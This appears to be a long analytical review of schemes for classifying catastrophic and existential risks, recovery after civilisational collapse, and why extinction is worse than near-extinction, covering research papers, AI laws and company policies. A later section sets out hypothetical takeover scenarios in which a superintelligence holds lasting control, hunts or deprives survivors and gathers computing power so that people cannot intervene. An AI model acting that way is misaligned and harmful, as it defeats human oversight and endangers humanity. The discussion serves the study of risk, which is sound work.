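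Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population and recovery is still possible. Their examples are the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people (perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of those then alive), mass unemployment from automation that destabilises whole economies, and AI surveillance that lets governments control hundreds of millions of people. Because the threshold is based on people affected rather than deaths, an economic crisis could meet it by affecting 820 million people while killing very few of them. Predicting a catastrophe in this sense is therefore a much weaker claim than predicting that a tenth of humanity will die.

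A death-toll threshold also needs a time limit, and Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has none. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so 820 million will die in the next fourteen years even without a catastrophe. Some forecasting questions deal with this by asking whether the population will fall by at least 10 per cent within five years.

Stauffer and colleagues set an upper limit on global catastrophes as well as a lower one. A global catastrophe either kills at least 10 per cent of humanity or changes its future course, but recovery must remain possible. An existential risk is one that could cause extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. A permanent dictatorship that kept the farms, factories and power stations running would fit neither definition. It would not be a global catastrophe because recovery would be impossible, and it would not be existential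 because humanity would survive and society would not collapse.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's colours

Astronomers use a colour code, the Torino scale, to tell the public how worried to be about a particular asteroid. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) propose a similar code for every large risk. They give each type of event one of six colours, based mainly on the chance that it will cause human extinction in the next hundred years. They match each colour to a level of response from a list by the risk researchers Tonn and Stiefel.

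| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Typical example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | A crisis about to start a world war | Extreme war footing |
| Red | 10–100% | Failure to control AI | Rationing and strict regulation |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects as large as the one that built the atomic bomb |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major public programmes, such as a carbon tax |
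| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact | Small programmes and tax incentives |
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant | None |

The bands are deliberately wide because Turchin and Denkenberger think that nobody can estimate most of these probabilities to better than a factor of ten, and that the right response rarely depends on more precision. For example, society would respond in much the same way to an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth as to one with a 25 per cent chance.

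Smaller disasters also get a colour because they might lead to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest assuming that any global catastrophe has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. They don't use these figures as a formula, but multiplying a disaster's probability by the relevant figure gives several of the colours in the paper. They estimate a 10 per cent chance of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity this century. One per cent of that is 0.1 per cent, at the top of the yellow band, and they colour natural pandemics yellow. They also suggest a chance of about 10 per cent for nuclear war followed by collapse, and a tenth of that is 1 per cent, which is orange.

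Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red for reasons other than its probability. Their second chart, which sorts risks by size as well as probability, places an AI with the wrong goals among events that would destroy all life on Earth, and gives it a 1 to 10 per cent chance this century if nobody tries to prevent it. That probability alone would make it orange. They justify red by saying that AI is widely recognised as the most serious existential risk, and that such an AI might spread through the universe and stop other civilisations from arising. Expert estimates for AI range from "impossible" to "inevitable", and the scale explicitly allows people to agree on a colour when they cannot agree on a number. The red rating is therefore a judgement about how seriously to take AI, and does not imply a probability of at least 10 per cent.

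Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a risk may also deserve to move up one colour if it needs action within about five years. In 2017 they wrote that AI would be purple if people could be sure that human-level or stronger AI would arrive within a century and probably turn out badly.

A colour doesn't show whether a catastrophe would be terminal. Orange covers both a 10 per cent fall in the world's food production, which Turchin and Denkenberger expect about once a century and which might kill a tenth of humanity, and a runaway swarm of self-replicating machines that kills everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger justify this grouping by arguing that a disaster with some survivors is about as dangerous to any particular voter or politician as one with none, and calls for similar precautions. The grouping seems reasonable for a public warning, but it is less helpful for deciding how much extra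 to spend on preventing outcomes nobody could recover from.

### Why Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single scale

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, divides the possible outcomes of an AI-related process into four: recoverable disruption or catastrophe, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment, and extinction. All but the first are terminal. The outcomes need not occur in sequence. A society could reach permanent disempowerment without any disaster, by handing over more and more decisions and losing the means to take them back. Outcomes can also overlap, as they would if civilisation recovered from a collapse but remained permanently under machine control.

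Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of the world by three quantities: biological survival, the capacity of civilisation, and human agency, meaning people's practical ability to set objectives and change course. They refuse to combine these into one measure of damage. In one possible future, eight billion people could live in comfort but have permanently lost any influence over what happens. In another, most of humanity could have died, but a free group of survivors has kept enough knowledge and organisation to rebuild. The second future has a far higher death toll, but only the first is terminal. A single measure would have to weigh lives against agency, and the three quantities have no common unit.

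Even a full description of the damage does not show whether a society can recover. Two ruined societies might have lost the same number of people, factories and institutions, but if only one still has the means to rebuild, only the other has collapsed irreversibly. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore require separate evidence that a loss is permanent, and they insist that a low chance of recovery is not the same as no chance. Under Greaves's approach, by contrast, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling is already terminal. Sienicki and Sienicki would first have to decide whether a 1 per cent chance is a "realistic" way back, and they give no figure for that.

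Keeping the outcomes separate makes the probabilities harder to combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after some AI disaster humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, and the same chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying the three gives a 73 per cent chance of avoiding them all, but that is correct only if the outcomes are independent. The chance is 90 per cent if they always happen together, and 70 per cent if no two can happen together.

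The total must also include terminal outcomes that no catastrophe precedes. In the paper's notation, slightly simplified:

P(terminal) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(terminal without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and Q is the chance of avoiding every terminal outcome after C. If C has a probability of 10 per cent and Q is 95 per cent, the terminal risk from C is 0.5 per cent. A 2 per cent chance of gradual disempowerment would raise the total terminal risk to 2.5 per cent. Someone who watched only for events with a large death toll would then miss four fifths of the terminal risk.

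A government with a limited budget may have to choose between preventing collapse and preventing disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to rank the two, so their scheme can't guide that choice. Greaves's test could rank them, once someone had assigned a value to each future.

### Laws and company policies

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is unusual among official texts in naming extinction. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* recounts that Congress passed it with support from both parties and required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment. The statute, as published on govinfo, has three levels and gives no death toll for any of them. The lowest is a catastrophic incident, which severely disrupts the population, economy or government of an area and may exceed what state and local authorities can handle. The two higher levels are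 global catastrophic risk and existential risk.

The RAND study *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) charts hazards by the geographic extent of their consequences and other features. Grey and Segerie reprint the chart, which is qualitative and sets no threshold.

Laws written for AI set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the most capable AI models, which it calls frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which such a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful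 human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A frontier model that stole more than $1 billion worth of property in one incident, on its own initiative, would meet the definition even if nobody were hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, sets the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Neither SB 53 nor the June text of the RAISE Act has a separate category for extinction or any other terminal outcome.

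The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no minimum death toll for the "systemic" risks it covers. It requires developers to assess four in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also lists several features that make a risk more systemic. One of them, that the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, is the closest the code comes to the distinction between terminal and endurable catastrophes, but it can also apply to harm far smaller than a global catastrophe.

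AI companies set thresholds for harm between those in the laws and those used by researchers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to prevent "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used almost the same figures for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's two capability levels, High and Critical, share the same threshold for harm and differ in what the model can do. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a Critical one could open up unprecedented new routes. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework mentioned existential risk only as part of its definition of catastrophic risk.

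Measured in lives, these floors are far from extinction. Fifty people are about one in every 160 million alive. A disaster that killed 5,000 would be severe by OpenAI's standard, but it would have to be 2,000 times larger to match the clear example in the 2008 book, and 164,000 times larger to kill a tenth of humanity. Extinction would then require only ten times as many deaths, but the cause would have to reach people who are widely dispersed and live in very different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that anyone arguing that a cause would lead to extinction has to explain how it would reach them all, and that evidence of global disruption is not enough.

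Low legal floors make sense because a floor decides when a company must take precautions or tell the authorities. A law that applied only to the death of 820 million people would apply too late to be useful. The shared vocabulary causes difficulty, though, because a company that reports a "catastrophic" risk from its model and a researcher who forecasts a "catastrophe" from AI may mean events that differ in size by a factor of 100,000 or more.

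### Five events under each scheme

The table applies the schemes to five imagined events. The pandemic's survivors recover within a few decades. The nuclear war kills half of humanity, and the survivors may or may not rebuild. A small group runs the dictatorship with the help of AI and without mass killing. The extinction is sudden. Turchin and Denkenberger's row shows only their size categories, because assigning a colour also requires a probability.

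The dictatorship causes the most disagreement because it leaves people alive, and most of the numerical floors are set in deaths or money. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as humanity's loss of influence but don't specify how influence is shared among people, so it is unclear whether humanity has lost control when a few dictators still have it. The 50-death incident falls just short of California's floor of more than 50 victims, but one additional serious injury would meet it.

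| Scheme | AI incident, 50 deaths | Pandemic kills 10% | Nuclear war kills half | Permanent AI-backed dictatorship | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 classes | None | None (endurable) | None, or crunch if no recovery | Crunch or shriek | Bang |
| Bostrom, 2013 classes | None | None | None, or permanent stagnation | Permanent stagnation or flawed realisation | Human extinction |
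| Bostrom, 2013 grid | Local | Global, endurable for survivors | Global or wider, depending on recovery | Pan-generational, crushing | Pan-generational, crushing |
| Torres | Local, generational | Global, generational, endurable | Global, endurable, duration uncertain | Global, transgenerational, endurable; existential if bad enough | Global, transgenerational, terminal |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Too small | Global catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Global catastrophe if the damage is serious | Global catastrophe |
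| Stauffer and colleagues | Too small | Global catastrophe | Global catastrophe, or existential if society never recovers | No clear place | Existential |
| Grey and Segerie | Individual or local | Catastrophic | Catastrophic, or existential if no recovery | Existential | Existential |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Too small | Global catastrophe | Global catastrophe or collapse | No category | Human extinction |
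| Sienicki and Sienicki | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable, or irreversible collapse | Permanent disempowerment, arguably | Extinction |
| US Act of 2022 | Catastrophic incident at most | Global catastrophic | Global catastrophic | Global catastrophic | Existential |
| California, SB 53 | Just below the floor | Catastrophic if a frontier model contributed | Catastrophic if a frontier model contributed | Outside, unless one incident reaches the floor | Catastrophic if a frontier model contributed |
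| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Below the floor | Critical harm if a frontier model contributed | Critical harm if a frontier model contributed | Outside, unless it reaches the floor | Critical harm if a frontier model contributed |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | Systemic if a covered model contributed | Systemic if a covered model contributed | Systemic if a covered model contributed | Systemic if a covered model contributed |
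| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Below the floor | Severe harm if its model contributed | Severe harm if its model contributed | Outside, unless it reaches the floor | Severe harm if its model contributed |

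## How an endurable catastrophe can become terminal

Under several of these schemes, nobody could classify a nuclear war that killed half of humanity without knowing whether the survivors would rebuild. The same is true of almost any disaster that leaves survivors, so classifying one requires some idea of how recovery works and what could prevent it.

### Three chances to avoid extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three points at which people can stop a disaster from ending in extinction. They can prevent it from starting. If that fails, they can respond before it grows into a global catastrophe. If that fails too, some people may still survive and rebuild, which the paper calls resilience. The probability that a particular risk causes extinction within a given period is then:

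p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the disaster starts, g is the probability that it becomes a global catastrophe once it has started, and e is the probability that such a catastrophe causes extinction, either at once or in the long run. The product is large only if all three factors are. A disaster that people almost always catch early contributes little to p, even if nobody could survive it at full strength.

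Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of starting this century and a 25 per cent chance of spreading worldwide if it does. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 5 per cent. The table shows what happens if only e changes.

| Chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction (e) | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction | Chance of a global catastrophe without extinction |
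|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

In the first row, 49 out of 50 global catastrophes leave survivors who carry on, while in the last row nine out of ten kill everyone. Someone who estimated only the chance of a global catastrophe would treat these as the same risk.

The model covers only extinction. To separate terminal catastrophes from endurable ones, e would also have to include the chance of terminal outcomes that people survive, such as an irreversible collapse or a permanent dictatorship.

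Expert estimates suggest that e varies widely between hazards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) reproduces the median answers to the 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. For natural pandemics, the median was 5 per cent for an event that kills more than a billion people and 0.05 per cent for extinction, a ratio of 100 to one. The ratio was ten to one for nuclear wars and five to one for the biggest engineered pandemic. Dividing one median by another is crude, and a billion deaths is only one possible threshold for a global catastrophe, but the respondents evidently thought that some disasters were much more likely than others to lead to extinction.

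A disaster can kill everyone directly only if it reaches everyone. A gamma-ray burst might do so by striking the whole planet. A pandemic might spread widely enough as infected people travel, although it would also have to infect submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think any other disaster would reach everyone only by an extraordinary chance, unless an agent, human or not, was deliberately trying to make that happen. They call this last case agency risk.

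A disaster can also cause extinction indirectly. It may ruin the environment, as an asteroid would if its dust stopped crops from growing for many years. Or it may destroy an ability that people need to survive later dangers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare two nuclear wars. One starts with a false alarm and causes a nuclear winter that kills everybody. In the other, some people survive the war but never recover, and they are later killed by a disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. The second war is terminal even if the last death comes centuries later.

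Two disasters in quick succession can likewise cause harm that neither could cause alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, a war might use up the food reserves and break the international cooperation that people would need to survive a pandemic the following year.

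### From collapse to extinction

The most detailed attempt to estimate part of e is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water and government, for more than six months. She considers three starting points and assesses whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

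| Initial deaths | Initial survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's guess at how many survive the aftermath | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Tens of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to tens of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and temporary climate change | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

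Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere in the first case. If it did, most of the four billion initial survivors would die. Food stocks could feed billions for only a few months to a year, and Rodriguez expects violent competition for them. Once few enough people were left, the remaining supplies might last a decade or more. During this "grace period", people could learn to farm, fish and find clean water. Many would not need to learn, because between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming.

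The more than 100 explorers of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that such expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of it. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have knives, matches, plastic sheeting and libraries.

Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because humanity needs so few people to continue. The minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, is between 100 and 1,000 people. Survivors would probably live in many separate groups, and a drought or an epidemic that destroyed one group would usually spare the others. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the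 chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. With eight groups of a million, the chance is 92 per cent, but that requires believing that a million people would almost certainly fail to keep even a small community alive.

Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, meaning that 99.999 to 99.9999 per cent of humanity has died, even before allowing for any damage to the climate. The guess is rough. Rodriguez reports spending only one or two hours on violence after a collapse, and the estimates of food supplies rely on poor sources. The calculation also understates the danger if one cause could destroy many groups of survivors together. But even if the estimate is wrong by a large factor, a catastrophe that killed 90 per cent of humanity would still be unlikely to end in extinction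 within a generation.

### From survival to recovery

Avoiding extinction is only the first part of recovery, because a collapse would still be terminal if the survivors never rebuilt.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably rebuild even if 99 per cent of people died. About 80 million would remain, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC. They would be much better placed than people were then, because many tools, buildings and books would survive, along with some people who knew how to use them. MacAskill points to Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people and the population returned to its earlier level within about a decade. Hiroshima's recovery is encouraging evidence of people's determination to rebuild, but the city had an intact country around it, and survivors of a global collapse would have no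 outside help.

MacAskill also doubts that climate change would cause a collapse. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that farming would suffer badly in the tropics but less in temperate regions, and that land would thaw at higher latitudes. The damage would be greatest in poor countries that had done least to cause it.

Ord makes a similar argument about geography. New Zealand is an unlikely target in a nuclear war, and the surrounding ocean would protect it from the worst of a nuclear winter, so Ord thinks civilisation could continue there. Michael Aird is less confident of this in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*. New Zealand imports its refined fuel and most of its machinery, so it could feed itself for a long time and still lose much of its industry as the equipment wore out.

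Past recoveries took from decades to millennia. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the Black Death, and the city of Rome did not regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the fall of the western empire. Among early farming societies, most large population declines lasted between 100 and 500 years. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, expects survivors of a near-extinction to regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years, once they can communicate and grow as fast as early farmers did.

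A catastrophe could still be endurable if recovery took 20,000 years, which is longer than the whole history of agriculture. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, Maher and Baum measure the stakes against the billion or so years that the Earth will remain habitable. A 20,000-year delay would take up 0.002 per cent of that time, though it would span hundreds of human generations.

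The most common doubt about recovery concerns fuel and ore. The first industrial societies used coal and metals that lay near the surface, and people have already dug up much of both. Ruined cities would contain plenty of refined metal, so fuel is probably the harder problem. MacAskill made an exception for it in August 2022, when he wrote on Twitter about recovery "unless we've used up all fossil fuels". He also recommended an essay in which the scientist Lewis Dartnell concludes that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult. Hanson replies that historical growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay points out, this isn't fully convincing, because there may be a minimum below which growth stops. Nobody knows how often a farming society would industrialise if left to itself, because although farming civilisations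 arose independently in several parts of the world, trade already connected much of it by the time of the Industrial Revolution.

Humanity might also collapse more than once. If it had a 90 per cent chance of recovering each time (another invented figure), it would have only a 59 per cent chance of recovering from five collapses in a row. The odds might worsen with each collapse, because every industrial age would burn more of the remaining fuel. Experience of collapse may instead help, since early farming societies that suffered frequent declines tended to recover faster, but modern civilisation has had little such experience.

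Haydn Belfield, who reviews the subject in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, considers both extinction after a collapse and permanent failure to recover unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks it more important to ask what ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Carl Shulman, whose views the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay discusses, similarly suggests that a weakening of liberal values after a nuclear war could affect the long-run future at least as much as the risk of extinction does. The essay argues that today's world is unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards. After a collapse, history could take a different course, and the society that industrialised next might be a dictatorship. If it used its technology to make its rule permanent, the catastrophe would be terminal even though industry had recovered.

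### How smaller harms add up

These studies begin with a single enormous disaster. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that humanity could reach the same end more slowly, through shocks that would do little damage to a healthier society. They borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in whatever the hazard strikes, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between the two, which here comes from putting those buildings in an earthquake zone. As Liu and colleagues put it, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". They don't assign numbers to the three terms, so the formula is mainly a reminder that a hazard's size does not determine the harm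 it does. If any term were zero, the risk would be zero too.

Some vulnerabilities exist because people have failed to build a defence, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. Others are by-products of things people have built. Much of the world depends on a few species of staple crop, so a single engineered plant disease could threaten the food supply of many countries at once. Governments maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. A country that keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack accepts a higher risk of accidental war in return for a stronger deterrent.

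Liu and colleagues apply this to AI systems far short of superintelligence. Better surveillance could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic, but the same tools could help a totalitarian government find its opponents. They could also reveal where nuclear weapons are hidden, which would make a first strike more tempting. Even without causing a catastrophe themselves, such systems could weaken the world's defences against one or lower its chances of recovering afterwards.

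*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops this idea by contrasting two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an AI existential catastrophe would be a sudden, large-scale event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from different AI systems would gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. Society may partly recover between shocks, but it becomes more fragile over time.

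Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with an imagined "perfect storm" in 2040. Before the final crisis, AI-generated propaganda has made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals use poorly secured household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and citizens no longer trust them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the world economy has split into rival blocs.

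The crisis then unfolds in a sequence:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents and leaves billions of people in the dark.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow.
3. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful that governments struggle to restore order.
4. Faults in other AI systems become worse under the strain and disrupt hospitals and communications.
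5. Countries preoccupied with their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that the collapse might be irreversible. The sequence explains well how a local failure could become a global catastrophe, but nothing in it makes the end state permanent, since people can repair power grids and wars end. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more tightly connected. COVID-19, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, which raises g in the three-stage model, but it has much less bearing on e, as the world's recovery from COVID-19 illustrates.

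The scenario would need something more to become terminal. The wars might release several of the engineered pathogens and reduce humanity to tens of thousands of people, the level at which Rodriguez begins to expect extinction. Survivors might find too little accessible fuel to industrialise again. Or one government might keep its surveillance system and weapons working while its rivals collapsed, and use them to establish a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Such a dictatorship would need a reliable power supply, so it becomes less likely as the blackouts get worse. If none of this happened, the perfect storm would be an endurable catastrophe, though possibly the worst in history.

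The accumulative hypothesis is useful even if the harms it describes do not necessarily end in a terminal catastrophe. It draws attention to harms that a government might otherwise dismiss as too small, and Kasirzadeh recommends that regulators in different sectors share information about how these harms combine. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, does not require a collapse.

### When the hazard does not pass

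Most research on recovery assumes that the disaster eventually ends. Dust falls out of the atmosphere, an epidemic runs out of people to infect, and armies run out of missiles. The survivors then face a badly damaged world, but nothing in it is deliberately working against them. A superintelligence that had taken control would still be there after the initial disaster and could deliberately stop the survivors from recovering.

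This undermines each of Rodriguez's main reasons for optimism. Survivors could not count on a grace period if the AI held the warehouses and fuel depots. Regions that escaped the initial disaster might not stay safe, because the AI could move into them later. And the fates of separate groups would no longer be independent if one agent could find and attack them all.

A hazard that would wipe out most groups of people in a single strike may not cause extinction unless it keeps returning. If each of Rodriguez's 800 groups of 10,000 people has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, one strike has about a one in 3,000 chance of destroying them all. If the hazard keeps returning before the surviving groups can grow or divide, and each group faces the same odds each time, the chance that nobody is left rises to 92 per cent after the second strike and 99.9 per cent after the third. These figures assume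 a very effective attacker.

Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI could also plan around people's defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an agent trying to ensure that nobody survives can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. Their AI example is a system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. They suggest that isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges might help even against a deliberate attacker. But a refuge from a superintelligence would have to stay hidden, possibly for ever, whereas a refuge from a pandemic only has to keep a virus out.

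An indifferent AI could prevent recovery without pursuing the survivors. If it took over the best farmland, the mines and the power stations, people might survive for generations on whatever was left, with no way to regain the resources they needed to rebuild. It might also stop them from building anything that could threaten it, such as a rival AI. Kasirzadeh describes how such control could reinforce itself. More computing power makes the AI more capable, which helps it acquire more computing power and makes it harder for people to intervene. Kasirzadeh sees no natural limit on a superintelligence comparable to the one on predators, which go hungry and decline in number when they eat too much of their prey.

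If this is right, e could be close to 100 per cent for a superintelligence with lasting control, and storing food or building shelters would do little to reduce the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against spending much on a factor that is close to 100 per cent and hard to change. Halving any of the three factors halves the probability of extinction, so people should work on the ones they can halve most easily. For a superintelligence, that would mean preventing it from seeking control, or stopping it before it gained control worldwide.

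But an AI's control might not last. An AI could disable the power grid before it had any way to maintain its own computers, and so shut itself down. It might finish its task and halt, or leave for somewhere with more energy and raw materials. Once it had stopped or left, the evidence about recovery from other catastrophes would apply again. If an AI killed 90 per cent of humanity and then broke down in its second year, the 800 million survivors would be in much the same position as those in Rodriguez's second case, though perhaps with a better climate. They would probably avoid extinction and might well rebuild.

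The outcome would depend on when the AI stopped and what condition it left the planet in. If it had reduced humanity to a few thousand people, or changed the atmosphere so much that crops could not grow, humanity could not recover even after the AI stopped. If survivors did recover, the knowledge that helped them rebuild might include how to make the same kind of AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay warns that the conflict and mistrust that follow a catastrophe could make countries race to develop advanced AI less cautiously than before.

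## How much worse a terminal catastrophe is

People might recover from a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of them. In a world of 8.2 billion people, it would kill about 8.1 billion, and a catastrophe that killed everybody would kill only 82 million more. The two are almost equally bad in terms of deaths, but the second is much worse if we also count the loss of the generations that might have followed.

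### Parfit's three outcomes

In a passage that Bostrom quotes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

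The reason is how much time may lie ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If those billion years were one day, 10,000 years of civilisation would last less than a second. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild and have the rest of that day, which the 100 per cent war would rule out.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

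Bostrom puts numbers on this loss, beginning with people who never leave the Earth.

1. Suppose that the Earth can support at least a billion people at a time for a billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life.
2. If each life lasts about 100 years, at least 10^16 people could live in the future.
3. A millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8.
4. Cutting the risk of extinction by that amount therefore saves 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation.

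A reduction too small to measure would thus be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom considers this figure conservative, since a billion people is only about an eighth of the present population and the estimate leaves out space. If people settled other star systems, there could be at least 10^34 years of human life, and if most future minds ran on computers, at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if this last figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, Bostrom says, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His numbers multiply out to 10^30. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, but it shows that we can't check figures of this size by intuition.

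On the Earth-only estimate, the difference between Parfit's two wars is over a million times greater than the difference between peace and the first war. But this assumes that the survivors of the first war are certain to recover. If they had a 10 per cent chance of never rebuilding, the expected loss from that war would be 10^15 lives, and the difference between the two wars would be only nine times the difference between peace and the first. If they had a better than even chance of never rebuilding, Parfit's ranking would be reversed. Nearly all the expected loss from a war that kills 99 per cent of people may therefore come from the chance that it is terminal.

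Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from this arithmetic called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as an aid to people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can remove every risk of extinction, so the worst case is always that everyone is about to die, and under maximin people should simply enjoy the time they have left. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects to maxipok because people can also improve the long-term future without changing existential risk, such as by influencing which values and institutions become locked in.

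Bostrom openly states the moral assumptions behind the arithmetic, which are that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person exists yet. The arithmetic also depends on the factual assumption that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will probably not die out soon afterwards from another cause. And it treats a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people as equal in value to saving a smaller number for certain, which some philosophers reject as fanatical.

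### Whether future people count

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed this practice in a lecture on human extinction, *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (Australian Treasury, May 2026). At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the whole future is worth only about 20 years of the present, and Parfit's argument fails. But the same rate makes one life today worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now, and Leigh doubts that many people would accept this. Discounting makes more sense for income, which richer descendants will need less, than for their survival.

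Person-affecting views raise a more basic objection. According to these views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is harmed by never being born. Only harm to people alive at the time counts, not the loss of the 10^16 possible people. The first war kills 99 times as many people as the second one adds, so the difference between peace and the first war is much greater than the difference between the two wars. Extinction is still horrific on this view because it kills 8.2 billion people. But if everyone became infertile and lived out a comfortable life, there would be little to regret on a strict person-affecting view beyond the last generation's sadness and practical difficulties.

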